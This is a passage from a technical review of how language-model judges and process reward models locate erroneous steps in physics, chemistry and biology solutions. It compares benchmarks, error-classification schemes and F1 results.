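A step number is the easiest reply to score because a program only has to compare it with the number the human annotators chose. It also shows how the judge went wrong. In the block example, the error is in step 3, so a judge that answers 2 has raised a false alarm on a sound step, and one that answers 4, or −1 for no error, has missed the error.

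The drawback is that the number comes without a reason. A judge could answer 3 for a wrong reason, such as that the weight should be 50 N, and still get full credit. It could also be right by chance. A solution with 13 steps has 14 possible replies, so a random guess is right about 7% of the time. Sun and colleagues had their annotators record the type and cause of each error, which lets them sort a judge's misses by type. But the judge doesn't have to state a cause, so they can't check whether its reason was correct.

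Their prompt asks the judge to critique the solution step by step and to put the final number in a box, so the judge can write its analysis before answering. The numbering is less clear, because the prompt describes the steps as "indexed from 0" but the template labels the first one as step 1. A judge that copied the label would answer 3 for the block, while one that counted from 0 would answer 2 and lose the point despite finding the right step.

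Ai and colleagues collect much more from each reply. Their benchmark has 2,400 solutions, averaging 20.8 steps, to problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, some with images. For every step, the judge returns 1 or 0, one of seven error types and a brief explanation. They can therefore measure separately whether a judge detects an error and whether it identifies the type. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the right verdict on 85.1% of steps, but its accuracy on error types was only 44.9%. The lower figure may partly reflect missed errors, since a judge that marks a wrong step as correct doesn't assign it an error type.

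The figure for verdicts is also less impressive than it looks, because only 21.6% of the steps in the benchmark are wrong and a judge that called every step correct would score about 78%. This weakness of averaging over all steps is one reason Sun and colleagues calculate an F1 score from separate accuracies on flawed and correct solutions. A judge that never reported an error would have an F1 score of zero.

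To produce the triple, the judge has to copy out the full text of every step, so its reply is longer than the solution it assesses. Small models may not manage the format at all. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with three billion parameters, scored 11.5%, while a judge that called every step incorrect would be right about 22% of the time. A likely explanation is that many of the model's replies were not lists in the required form. After Ai and colleagues trained it on examples of such evaluations, it scored 81.3%.

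Labelling every step also brings back the problem of inherited errors, which asking for a single step number avoids. The friction in step 4 of the block solution follows correctly from a wrong normal force, and the prompt contains no rule for labelling such a step. PANEL also could not use this prompt unchanged, because the prompt gives the judge the correct final answer. The judge must first solve the problem with that answer as a hint, then assess the solution. This should help with the block, since a judge given the answer of 1.9 m/s² is more likely to look for a missing force. But the prompt ends by forbidding any text outside the required format, which a model without a separate thinking phase could interpret as leaving it no place to write its own solution.

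As in PANEL, the explanation comes after the verdict and is left empty for correct steps. Ai and colleagues score the verdicts and error types but not the explanations, which are harder to mark because two differently worded explanations can describe the same error.

The format in *ScalePRM* removes both of PANEL's problems by putting the rationale before the verdict and giving correct steps a rationale too, so a reader can see why the judge accepted a step. If the judge accepts the 49 N in step 3 and its rationale doesn't mention the rope, the reader knows what it overlooked. A program can still extract the verdicts, because each entry ends with a fixed sentence. The output is longer, however, because the judge has to analyse every step, including those that nobody doubts. The rationales are also difficult to score, especially for correct steps, which have no fault to identify.

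Rahman and colleagues produced their training examples with a prompted judge whose instructions are stricter than PANEL's. The judge must mark a step incorrect if it has "any errors or omissions", which is reasonable for a finished solution but would cause trouble in a search that builds a solution one step at a time. A worked example about compound interest covers inherited errors. A student miscalculates 1.0175²⁰ as 1.419 instead of 1.415, then divides by the result and rounds correctly to the nearest dollar. The model reply marks all three steps as incorrect, including the rounding, because its input was wrong. By this rule, steps 3, 4 and 5 of the block solution would all fail.

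Rahman and colleagues' experiments also offer some evidence on whether a rationale improves the verdict. They trained two judges from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one that writes only verdicts and one that writes a rationale before each verdict. On ProcessBench, the mathematics benchmark for finding the first error, the judge without rationales had the higher F1 score, 67.5 against 65.7. It led by 1.6 to 4.1 points with each of the six methods they used to produce the training examples.

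The result reversed when Rahman and colleagues used the judges to reward another model during training. The solver trained with the rationale-writing judge averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, and the one trained with the other judge averaged 44.1%. They attribute the higher score to the richer feedback in the rationales. But the reward in this comparison depended only on the final "Yes" or "No" and on whether the solution had the right form, so the solver never received the rationales, which could have helped only by changing the judge's verdict.

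These results don't settle whether PANEL's judge is less accurate because it gives its verdict first. The judges in *ScalePRM* were trained on about 63,000 checked solutions, so the one without rationales had many examples from which to learn to give verdicts directly. PANEL's judge has no such training and depends on its prompt. The *ScalePRM* experiments also covered only mathematics. A direct test would run PANEL's physics prompt twice on solutions with labelled steps, once as written and once with an analysis before the verdict.

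## Mathematical, conceptual, logical and factual errors

PANEL's prompts use error classes only to guide the judge's search for mistakes. Other researchers use similar classes to count a solver's mistakes or to choose a remedy for each one. Their definitions differ, so the same wrong step can be a mathematical error in one paper and a conceptual error in another.

### The classes in PANEL's prompts

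In Li and colleagues' prompts, a *mathematical error* is a wrong calculation or, in physics and chemistry, a wrong unit conversion or misapplied formula. A *conceptual error* is a misapplied principle or an incorrect assumption or simplification. A *logical error* is a contradiction, an unjustified jump, or a misreading of the problem or an earlier step. The biology prompts also include the *factual error*, which is a wrong fact or term or a misread experimental result.

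The table gives an invented example of each.

| Class | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | "72 km/h is 72 × 3.6 = 259 m/s." It is 72 / 3.6 = 20 m/s. | "2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O, so 4 mol of hydrogen react with 4 mol of oxygen." They react with 2 mol. | "100 of the 400 seedlings are white, a fraction of 0.4." It is 0.25. |
| Conceptual | "The satellite circles the Earth at constant speed, so no net force acts on it." Gravity constantly changes its direction. | "The catalyst shifts the equilibrium towards the product." It speeds up both directions equally. | "The bacteria mutated because they needed to survive the antibiotic." Need doesn't cause mutations. |
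| Logical | "The radius is 4 cm." The problem gives 4 cm as the diameter. | "Some oxygen is left over." An earlier step showed that the oxygen runs out first. | "Most enzymes are proteins and this molecule is a protein, so it is an enzyme." Many proteins are not enzymes. |
| Factual | No such class | No such class | "A human sperm cell has 46 chromosomes." It has 23. |

The two empty cells leave some errors without a clear category. Suppose a solver writes that a sulphate ion has a charge of 3−, when it is 2−. This is not a miscalculation, a misunderstood principle or a contradiction, so it has no obvious place in the chemistry list. A judge should still reject the step, because the prompt requires steps to be chemically valid, but it has no reminder in the list to check such facts.

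Other errors fit two categories. One example is the misapplication of Newton's second law described in PANEL's first sample critique. The prompt classifies misapplying an equation as a mathematical error and misinterpreting Newton's laws as a conceptual one, and the second law is also an equation, force = mass × acceleration. The mathematical label would fit better if the solver added 2 kg and 3 m/s² to get 5 N, and the conceptual label would if it used the pull of a rope where the law requires the net force.

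### The pH of a very dilute acid

A solver has to find the pH of hydrochloric acid at 25 °C and a concentration of 10⁻⁸ moles per litre. The solver writes, "Hydrochloric acid releases all its hydrogen ions, so their concentration is 10⁻⁸ moles per litre and the pH is −log₁₀(10⁻⁸) = 8." This is wrong because a pH of 8 is basic, and adding acid to pure water can't make it basic.

The step ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself. To include them, note that the positive and negative charges in the solution must balance:

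[H⁺] = [Cl⁻] + [OH⁻]

The acid supplies 10⁻⁸ M of chloride, and in water at this temperature [H⁺] × [OH⁻] = 10⁻¹⁴. Writing x for [H⁺] gives

x = 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻¹⁴ / x, or x² − 10⁻⁸x − 10⁻¹⁴ = 0.

The positive solution is x = 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ M, so the pH is 6.98. The water supplies more than nine times as many hydrogen ions as the acid.

This mistake could fit any of the three classes in the chemistry prompt. It is mathematical if the solver misapplied a formula, conceptual if it wrongly assumed that the water's ions don't matter, and logical if it inferred the solution's total hydrogen ions from the acid's alone.

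One way to decide is to try the same step with another number. At 10⁻³ M it gives a pH of 3, which is right. The arithmetic is also correct, since −log₁₀(10⁻⁸) is 8. The solver used a good method where its condition doesn't hold. In *Reason, Reward, Refine*, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026) train small models to solve physics problems and count a principle applied outside its "validity conditions" as a conceptual error. PANEL has no such rule, but "conceptual" is still the best fit, because ignoring the water is an incorrect simplification. If the solver had set up the quadratic equation and then solved it wrongly, the error would clearly be mathematical.

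The label matters when it determines what happens next. In the training method that Jaiswal and colleagues use, GPT-4o compares a solution with a correct one, finds the first error and assigns it to one of three types, each with its own feedback:

- For a misread problem, the solver gets an instruction to reread it.
- For a misapplied concept, it gets the relevant principles and formulas from a physics reference.
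- For a calculation error, it gets a corrected result from a short Python program.

If a chemistry version of this system labelled the pH mistake a calculation error, the program might compute −log₁₀(10⁻⁸) and confirm the wrong answer. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong label leads to feedback that doesn't address the real failure.

The researchers trained four models with between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five physics benchmarks rose for all four models, from 32.5% to 53.9% for the smallest. But the researchers didn't test the three kinds of feedback separately or run a comparison in which every error got the same kind, so the gain doesn't show how much classifying the errors contributed.

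PANEL's critiques carry no label, and "Most of the hydrogen ions come from the water, so include them" is equally useful without one.

### A 9:3:3:1 ratio for linked genes

A biology problem crosses two plants that each have one dominant and one recessive version of each of two genes. The solver predicts that the four combinations of traits will appear among the offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1, which is correct if the plants pass on the two genes independently. *Linked* genes lie close together on the same chromosome, so a plant usually passes them on together. If it always did, and each parent had both dominant versions on one chromosome, the offspring would show either both dominant traits or neither, in the ratio 3:1.

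The right label for this error depends on why the solver treated the genes as independent. The table applies the definitions from PANEL and from LSR-Ben, the collection of solutions that Sun and colleagues labelled.

| What happened | PANEL | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The problem says that the genes are linked, and the solver writes that they are unlinked. | Logical | Factual |
| The problem names two real genes, and the solver wrongly recalls that they are on different chromosomes. | Factual | Knowledge |
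| The solver notes that the genes are linked but still uses 9:3:3:1. | Conceptual | Knowledge |
| The problem reports 264, 36, 36 and 64 offspring, and the solver concludes that they fit 9:3:3:1. | Factual | Logical |

In the last row, a 9:3:3:1 ratio would give about 225, 75, 75 and 25 offspring, so the solver has misread the data.

No row has the same label in both columns, and the word "factual" is especially misleading. In PANEL, it mainly means getting a fact of biology wrong. Sun and colleagues use it for a step that contradicts the problem, such as placing John in London when the problem says he lives in New York. Their nearest match to PANEL's factual errors is the *knowledge-based error*, in which the solver uses incorrect outside knowledge. The rates of "factual" errors under the two schemes therefore count different mistakes and can't be compared directly.

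A solution often doesn't show why the solver made an error. It may say only, "Both parents carry both versions of each gene, so the ratio is 9:3:3:1." If the problem mentions linkage, the error could be an oversight or a gap in knowledge about how linkage changes the ratio. An earlier step that repeats the word "linked" would rule out an oversight. Without such evidence, the label is a guess. "The genes are linked, so the ratio for independent genes doesn't apply" is a good critique in either case. The cause matters more for improving the solver, because rereading the problem helps with an oversight but not with a gap in knowledge.

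### Six classification schemes

Two other schemes cover related subjects. Zheng and colleagues gave the annotators of ProcessBench four kinds of mathematical error to look for. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had experts classify wrong answers to engineering problems. The table compares all six schemes. Its third column shows how each scheme classifies a misapplied formula, because they differ most on this.

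| Scheme | Classes | A misapplied formula | If several classes fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANEL, Li and colleagues | Mathematical, conceptual, logical; also factual in biology | Mathematical in physics and chemistry | No rule |
| ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues | Mathematical, logical, conceptual, completeness | Mathematical | No rule, as annotators don't label the class |
| LSR-Ben, Sun and colleagues | Knowledge, factual, computational, logical, other | Most likely knowledge | No rule |
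| ProJudgeBench, Ai and colleagues | Numerical calculation, symbolic calculation, visual interpretation, reasoning, knowledge, question understanding, no solution provided | Knowledge | No rule |
| EngTrace, Gull and colleagues | Six, including hallucination, wrong setup, wrong formula and calculation | Wrong formula, a kind of conceptual error | The first that applies, from hallucination to calculation |
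| Physics training, Jaiswal and colleagues | Problem miscomprehension, conceptual misapplication, calculation error | Conceptual misapplication | Miscomprehension, then conceptual misapplication, then calculation error |

PANEL and ProcessBench put misapplied formulas in the same category as arithmetic errors, while the other schemes class them as failures of knowledge or understanding. PANEL's "mathematical" category is therefore broader than LSR-Ben's "computational" one, which covers only miscalculations.

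Some error classes depend on the material being checked. Ai and colleagues need a class for misread images because many of their problems include images. They divide calculation errors into numerical ones, such as a wrong square root, and symbolic ones, such as a wrongly expanded bracket. Their "no solution provided" class covers refusals and endlessly repeated text. Completeness errors, such as a missing condition, make sense for the finished solutions in ProcessBench, but in PANEL they could conflict with the rule against faulting steps for being incomplete.

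An error that fits several classes gets the label with the highest priority. Suppose a problem gives a block's mass as 50 kg and the solver writes, "The block weighs 5 N." The solver has misread the mass and confused mass with weight. The correct weight is 490 N. Jaiswal and colleagues would label this a miscomprehension, because that type has priority. This order is sensible for repairs, since the solver needs the right mass before it can calculate the weight, but it is less suitable for counting errors, because the totals omit the confusion about weight.

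Zheng and colleagues didn't ask their annotators to label the class of an error, because they considered the task intractable. Gull and colleagues' results suggest it can be done. Three experts read 137 wrong answers from four models and went through the classes in a fixed order, giving each answer the first that applied. Their agreement was 0.91 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The fixed order probably helped, but Gull and colleagues didn't test labelling without it. Also, most of the errors were calculation slips, which are easier to recognise than a misunderstood principle.

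Even with an order, a classifier needs to know which part of a step to believe. In one test, Gull and colleagues altered a correct step about water flowing through a channel. The hydraulic radius is the area of the flow, A, divided by the length of channel wall and bed that it touches, P. The altered step read "R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m". The formula is upside down, but the step correctly divides the area, 6.48 m², by the length, 7.5 m, and gets the right result. When three models judged this step by itself, GPT-5 and Grok 4.6 called it a conceptual error, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro did not. The numbers suggest a slip in writing, though a student who copied the formula would still get the next problem wrong. None of the six schemes has a specific class for such slips.

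### Which errors occur in which subject

For each flawed solution in LSR-Ben, annotators labelled the class of the first error. The table shows the results for the three natural sciences.

| Class of the first error | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 19.6% | 13.0% | 43.5% |
| Factual (contradicts the problem) | 12.3% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| Computational | 18.4% | 46.5% | 4.7% |
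| Logical | 44.1% | 28.6% | 26.2% |
| Other | 5.6% | 2.2% | 19.9% |
| Number of flawed solutions | 179 | 185 | 191 |

Logical errors are the most common class in physics, computational errors in chemistry and knowledge errors in biology. With fewer than 200 solutions per subject, a share of about 45% has a sampling error of roughly 7 percentage points either way. The most common class in each subject leads by enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

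The choice of problems is a larger source of uncertainty. Sun and colleagues took theirs from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. A chemistry set with more questions about reaction mechanisms and fewer about quantities would probably produce fewer computational errors. Ai and colleagues used school and competition problems, many with images, and found that knowledge errors were more prominent in biology and chemistry. In LSR-Ben, by contrast, chemistry has the smallest share of knowledge errors of the three sciences. This difference may come partly from definitions, because Ai and colleagues explicitly count misapplied formulas as knowledge errors.

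The two teams also counted errors differently. Ai and colleagues labelled every wrong step, while Sun and colleagues labelled only the first. In ProJudgeBench, calculation errors occur fairly evenly throughout solutions, but reasoning errors become more frequent in later steps. If the same is true of LSR-Ben, its figures understate logical errors, because they often follow a mistake of another kind and so go uncounted.

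A solver's typical errors depend on its ability and the difficulty of the problem as well as the subject. On one set of physics problems, Jaiswal and colleagues found conceptual errors in 39% to 90% of the wrong answers from their small models before training. Gull and colleagues tested stronger models on engineering problems, and calculation slips caused most of the wrong answers that their experts read. An error counted as "calculation" only when no other class applied, so their order of priority doesn't explain this result. Conceptual errors were also rarer on easy problems than on harder ones.

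Given these limits, PANEL's biology list fits the LSR-Ben figures best, since it puts factual errors first and mathematical errors last. It may still miss many errors, because one in five biology errors in LSR-Ben fell outside the four named classes. The chemistry list, which begins with mathematical errors, also fits fairly well.

The physics list matches the errors in LSR-Ben least well. It puts logical errors last, although they are the largest class in LSR-Ben, and it has no class for factual errors, although knowledge errors are about as common as computational ones. The mismatch may be smaller than this suggests, because Sun and colleagues define a logical error as any conclusion that doesn't follow from the available information. That could include the claim that no net force acts on the satellite, which PANEL classes as a conceptual error. The order may also have little effect, since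 the judge reads the whole list before it replies.

### Effects of listing errors in the prompt

Neither Li and colleagues nor Ai and colleagues ran their judge both with and without its list of errors, so the effects of a list can only be inferred. Comparing the two benchmarks that cover science doesn't isolate those effects either. Ai and colleagues define all seven error types in their judge's prompt and Sun and colleagues list none, but the two teams also used different problems, solvers and reply formats.

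A critique prompt used as a checklist can help only with concepts the judge model has already learned. PANEL's biology prompt mentions Mendelian inheritance, which may lead the judge to check whether the genes in a 9:3:3:1 step are independent. The reminder is useless if the judge hasn't learned how linkage affects the ratio.

A list can also narrow the search if the judge treats it as complete. Zheng and colleagues guarded against this by telling their annotators to look beyond the four kinds of error and use their own expertise. PANEL's heading, "Common Errors to Look For", implies that other errors exist, but the prompt doesn't tell the judge to look for them. In chemistry, a judge that kept strictly to the list could check a step's arithmetic, principles and logic and still accept a charge of 3− on the sulphate ion.

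The list in the biology prompt could also lead the judge to reject a sound step, because it warns against "assuming ideal conditions". Suppose a problem states that a population is in Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, an idealised state with random mating and no natural selection. A gene has two versions, with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, and the solver correctly calculates that 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of individuals carry one copy of each. A judge that matched this step against the list might reject it for assuming ideal conditions, even though the problem specifies them. The instruction to judge a step "given the context" should prevent this, but only if the judge gives it more weight than the warning.

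## How often models find the wrong step

A checklist in the prompt helps only if the judge model can recognise the errors on it. LSR-Ben is the most direct test of this in physics, chemistry and biology. Sun and colleagues gave judges finished solutions and compared the step each judge reported with the step people had marked as the first error. The best judge found that step in just over half of the flawed physics solutions and in fewer than half of the flawed chemistry and biology solutions.

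### The LSR-Ben test

LSR-Ben contains 3,595 solutions, including 392 in physics, 391 in chemistry and 399 in biology. The rest are in computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. Fifteen models of widely varying ability, from Llama-3.2-3B to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote the solutions. Sun and colleagues kept the numbers of flawed and correct solutions nearly equal. In physics, for example, 179 of the 392 solutions (46%) are flawed.

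The three annotators of each solution also wrote down why the step they had marked was wrong. If they disagreed, they read each other's reasons, and each could change their answer or write a rebuttal. In a second round, they read the rebuttals and decided again.

Sun and colleagues asked 11 language models to give the number of the first wrong step, without showing them the correct answer. They also tested 13 process reward models (PRMs), using the first step each PRM rated as incorrect as its answer.

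The F1 score combines two accuracies. If *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge reports exactly the right step, and *b* is the share of correct solutions in which it reports no error, then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

Google's Gemini-3.8-flash found the first error in 98 of the 179 flawed physics solutions (54.7%) and accepted 188 of the 213 correct ones (88.3%). Its F1 score in physics is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, 2 × 54.7 × 88.3 / (54.7 + 88.3) = 67.6. An ordinary average would be higher, at 71.5, because the harmonic mean stays closer to the lower accuracy.

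### Scores in physics, chemistry and biology

The table gives F1 scores for some of the judges. The mathematics scores come from ProcessBench. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning at length before its reply. Sun and colleagues switched thinking off by default.

| Judge | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 67.6 | 55.3 | 61.6 | 83.4 |
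| Gemini-3.8-flash, thinking | 69.2 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.7 | 43.7 | 47.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 67.2 | 52.1 | 58.1 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.2 | 16.7 | 27.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained PRM | 48.7 | 40.8 | 33.6 | 78.3 |

Every judge scored higher in mathematics than in any of the sciences. Gemini scored 16 points higher in mathematics than in physics, and 28 points higher than in chemistry. The subject may not be the only reason. ProcessBench solutions average 7.1 steps, while the science solutions average about 13, so a model judging the science solutions has more steps to choose from and more chances to raise a false alarm. The two sets also had different solvers and annotators. A fair comparison would need mathematics and science solutions of the same length from the same solvers.

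Chemistry was the hardest of the three sciences for most of the judges in the table. Gemini found 54.7% of the first errors in physics but only 41.6% in chemistry. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, even with fewer than 200 flawed solutions in each subject. Gemini found 46.1% in biology, and chance could explain the difference between that figure and either of the others.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, found a similar gap between chemistry and physics in a quite different test. The solver could call tools, for example by running a chemistry program, and the judge had to decide whether each call was sound. GPT-5-Mini scored 0.82 on tool calls in physics, against 0.32 for random guessing, and 0.46 on those in general chemistry, against 0.38. These are not F1 scores in Sun and colleagues' sense, and the labels were assigned automatically and measure reachability.

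Thinking helped GPT-5.5 much more than Gemini. It added 14.5 points to GPT-5.5's score in physics, 8.4 in chemistry and 10.8 in biology, while Gemini gained less than 2 points in each. Sun and colleagues also tested four smaller Qwen3 models, which gained about 13 points on average in physics and chemistry but only 3 in biology. Thinking probably helped them less in biology because it lets a judge redo a calculation, whereas many biology errors are false claims about the subject, and a small model can't work out a fact it never learned. GPT-5.5 may have gained more in biology because it knows more.

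The next table shows the two parts of each score obtained without thinking. The first number in each cell is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the judge found the first error, and the second is the percentage of correct solutions it accepted.

| Judge | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 54.7 / 88.3 | 41.6 / 82.5 | 46.1 / 92.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.2 / 74.7 | 39.3 / 69.8 | 39.3 / 68.3 |
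| GPT-5.5 | 41.3 / 72.8 | 30.8 / 75.2 | 37.2 / 64.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.7 / 88.2 | 9.2 / 84.5 | 16.1 / 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 34.1 / 85.4 | 27.0 / 83.0 | 20.4 / 94.2 |

All five judges did worse on flawed solutions. Unclear labels can explain only a small part of this. After discussion, individual annotators matched the final label on at least 90% of the flawed solutions in each science, a far higher rate than any of the judges reached.

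The scoring is strict, however, because a judge that is one step off gets no credit. *Cliff* (2026) measures the distance in sentences between the first error a judge reports and the one human experts marked. By this measure, even Qwen3-32B agreed well with the experts. In LSR-Ben, where only an exact match counts, the same model found 27.1% of the first errors in physics. The problems also differed, so the more lenient measure may not explain the whole difference.

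### The larger of PANEL's two models

Llama-3.3-70B's results are the most relevant to PANEL, because Li and colleagues used it as both solver and judge. In the LSR-Ben test, it found the first error in about one in eight flawed physics solutions, one in eleven in chemistry and one in six in biology. Flawed chemistry solutions average 15 steps, so a judge that picked its reply at random would be right about 6% of the time, compared with 9.2% for Llama. Its high accuracy on correct solutions is therefore weak evidence that it can find errors, since a judge that rarely reports an error would also score well on them.

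These figures don't measure PANEL's own verdicts. Sun and colleagues show the judge the whole solution, while PANEL's judge sees only the steps up to the latest one. Seeing the rest can help, because an absurd final result, such as a stopping distance of 80 km for a braking car, gives the judge a reason to look back for the mistake. But PANEL's judge has an easier reply to give, since it only has to accept or reject one step and can't be marked wrong for naming the wrong one. It also has a prompt written for the subject. Nobody has published the accuracy of PANEL's verdicts on science solutions with labelled steps, so the net effect of these differences is unknown.

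Results from difficult mathematics suggest that asking for a simpler reply would not help Llama much. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematical experts graded all 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong. When asked for the first error, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 69.7 and Llama-3.3-70B had 2.5. Llama's score and its average accuracy of 49.4% imply that it found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed solutions and accepted about 98% of the correct ones. Pandit and colleagues found that other weak judges also marked nearly every step correct. When they instead asked for a verdict on every step and took the first one marked wrong, GPT-5's score rose to 75.7, but Llama's rose only to 7.3. Of the 23 models tested, 12 did better with separate verdicts and 11 did worse.

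Newer models have not solved this benchmark. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scored verdicts on every step instead of only the first error. This is easier here because the labels also count a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, so a judge that notices the first mistake can reject the steps that follow from it. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Opus missed 37.5% of the wrong steps. With Pandit and colleagues' prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, close to GPT-5's earlier score of 85.8. On DeltaBench, a set of long solutions that covers science, coding and general reasoning, Opus scored only 58.4.

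### Misses and false alarms by class of error

On a flawed solution, a judge can flag a correct step before the first error or miss the error. Sun and colleagues counted both mistakes for the four best language models and the four best PRMs. The table gives the averages as percentages of the flawed solutions in each class. The remainder of each row is the share in which the judge found the right step.

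| Class of the first error | Language models: false alarms | Language models: misses | PRMs: false alarms | PRMs: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 23.8 | 28.9 | 14.1 | 67.2 |
| Factual (contradicts the problem) | 23.8 | 22.1 | 21.7 | 51.2 |
| Computational | 27.9 | 36.3 | 22.3 | 54.7 |
| Logical | 30.0 | 25.1 | 23.8 | 50.5 |
| Other | 31.7 | 33.1 | 32.2 | 46.8 |
| All | 28.6 | 26.6 | 22.7 | 52.7 |

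These figures cover all of LSR-Ben, including the logic problems, which supply more than three quarters of the logical errors. The row for logical errors is therefore a poor guide to how often models find such errors in science solutions. The computational row is more relevant, since over half of its errors come from chemistry.

Process reward models (PRMs) missed two thirds of the knowledge errors. Most of these models were trained on mathematics, where a solution seldom depends on a fact about cells or molecules. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 48.7 in physics but 33.6 in biology, where knowledge errors are most common.

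Sun and colleagues conclude that language models are worst at noticing computational errors, which is true of the average across four models but of only two of them individually. GPT-5.5 missed 43.2% of these errors and Kimi-K2 missed 54.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed only 18.9%, its best result for any class of error, and Gemini missed more knowledge errors than computational ones. All four ran without thinking, so GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2 may have done poorly because they read the calculations without redoing them.

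The paper concludes that prompted language models report too many errors, and also that they report too few. Both can be true because the first conclusion is a comparison with PRMs, and a language model can raise more false alarms than a PRM while still missing a quarter of the errors. Language models raised a false alarm in 28.6% of flawed solutions and PRMs in 22.7%, but PRMs missed about twice as many errors.

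The second conclusion rests on the low accuracy of both kinds of judge on flawed solutions. For language models, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because accuracy also falls when a judge objects too early, such as by reporting step 2 when the error is in step 5. GPT-5.5 objected too early in 41.7% of flawed solutions and missed the error in only 18.1%, so its main problem is objecting too often. Gemini's failures were split almost evenly between early objections and missed errors.

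Some early objections may also be reasonable. Gemini objected to about 13% of the correct solutions, averaged over the nine subjects. It objected before the first error in 24.3% of the flawed solutions, even though these contain fewer sound steps to object to. The steps before an error may be harder to judge, or the annotators may have let some doubtful ones pass. Reading a sample of Gemini's objections would help settle this, but Sun and colleagues don't report one.

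### Prompted models and trained PRMs

The best prompted models beat every PRM in all three sciences, but they are probably much larger, so this is weak evidence about which method is better. At similar sizes the results are mixed. Qwen3-8B, prompted without thinking, scored 31.1 in physics, 25.6 in chemistry and 37.5 in biology. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM trained only on mathematics, scored 34.6, 32.5 and 22.9. The prompted model was clearly better in biology, and the PRM was clearly better in chemistry, where many errors are miscalculations.

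This comparison weakens one of the arguments for PANEL. Li and colleagues are right that step labels are scarce outside mathematics, but a mathematical PRM can still be of some use in other subjects. The 7-billion-parameter PRM scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B in physics and chemistry, though lower in biology. A researcher checking Llama's physics steps might have got better verdicts from the PRM than from Llama itself, but without any explanation of what was wrong.

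Training on a wider range of subjects has helped unevenly. VersaPRM, whose training data goes beyond mathematics, scored 44.3 in biology, the highest of any PRM that Sun and colleagues tested. It scored 31.0 in physics and 22.4 in chemistry, below the small mathematical PRM. It accepted only 24.2% of the correct physics solutions and wrongly flagged an error in the rest.

Training on labelled steps from the subject itself can make a larger difference, as Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found for medicine in *MedPRMBench*. They took sound chains of medical reasoning, had models insert errors of 14 types and had 86 physicians review the results. Their main score averages how well a judge identifies wrong steps and how well it identifies correct ones. The best of 20 prompted models, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4%. A process reward model (PRM) with only 8 billion parameters scored 86.6% after training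 on nearly 7,000 questions with labelled steps.

The comparison favours the PRM, because its training examples came from the same process that produced the test. An inserted error may also be easier to detect than one that a solver makes naturally. Even with these advantages, the PRM missed nearly half of the errors in which the reasoning skipped a prerequisite.

### What a reported error is worth

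Whether to believe a judge's report depends on how many of the solutions are flawed. The table applies Gemini's physics figures from Sun and colleagues to 1,000 solutions. The first column uses the same share of flawed solutions as LSR-Ben, and the second assumes a stronger solver, with fewer of them flawed.

| | 46% flawed | 10% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions | 460 | 100 |
| First error found (54.7% of these) | 252 | 55 |
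| Correct solutions | 540 | 900 |
| False alarm raised (11.7% of these) | 63 | 105 |
| Share of reports that name the true first error | At most 80% | At most 34% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but its warnings are less reliable when the solver is better, as in the second column. There are fewer errors to find there and more correct solutions to wrongly reject, so false alarms outnumber true reports by almost two to one.

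The shares are upper limits because the table leaves out reports that misidentify the faulty step in a flawed solution. Across all of LSR-Ben, Gemini objected to a step before the error in 24.3% of flawed solutions. If the rate in physics is similar, the shares fall to about 59% and 30%, and counting objections to steps after the error would lower them a little further.

A solution that Gemini accepts is more likely to be correct when errors are rare to begin with. If 46% of solutions were flawed, up to 30% of those it accepts would still contain an error. If 10% were flawed, at most about 5% of accepted solutions would, roughly half the rate before checking.

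The 11.7% in the table comes from a very low rate of false alarms on individual steps. Correct physics solutions in LSR-Ben average 11 steps. If the judge wrongly rejects 1.1% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it accepts a correct solution with probability

0.989¹¹ = 0.885,

which is close to Gemini's 88.3%. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's 72.8% corresponds to a rate of just under 3% per step. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in difficult solutions, so the rate for a typical step may be lower and the rate for a hard one much higher.

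Models seem to flag more solutions when the questions are harder. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* reports a test on 117 solutions to difficult science problems, all of which reached the right answer without a shortcut. A model that checked for wrong steps, much as judges do in ProcessBench, flagged 53.0% of them. This figure is an upper limit on false alarms, because a solution can reach the right answer without a shortcut and still contain a slip. But if even half of the flags were mistaken, the model would have flagged more than a third of the sound solutions.

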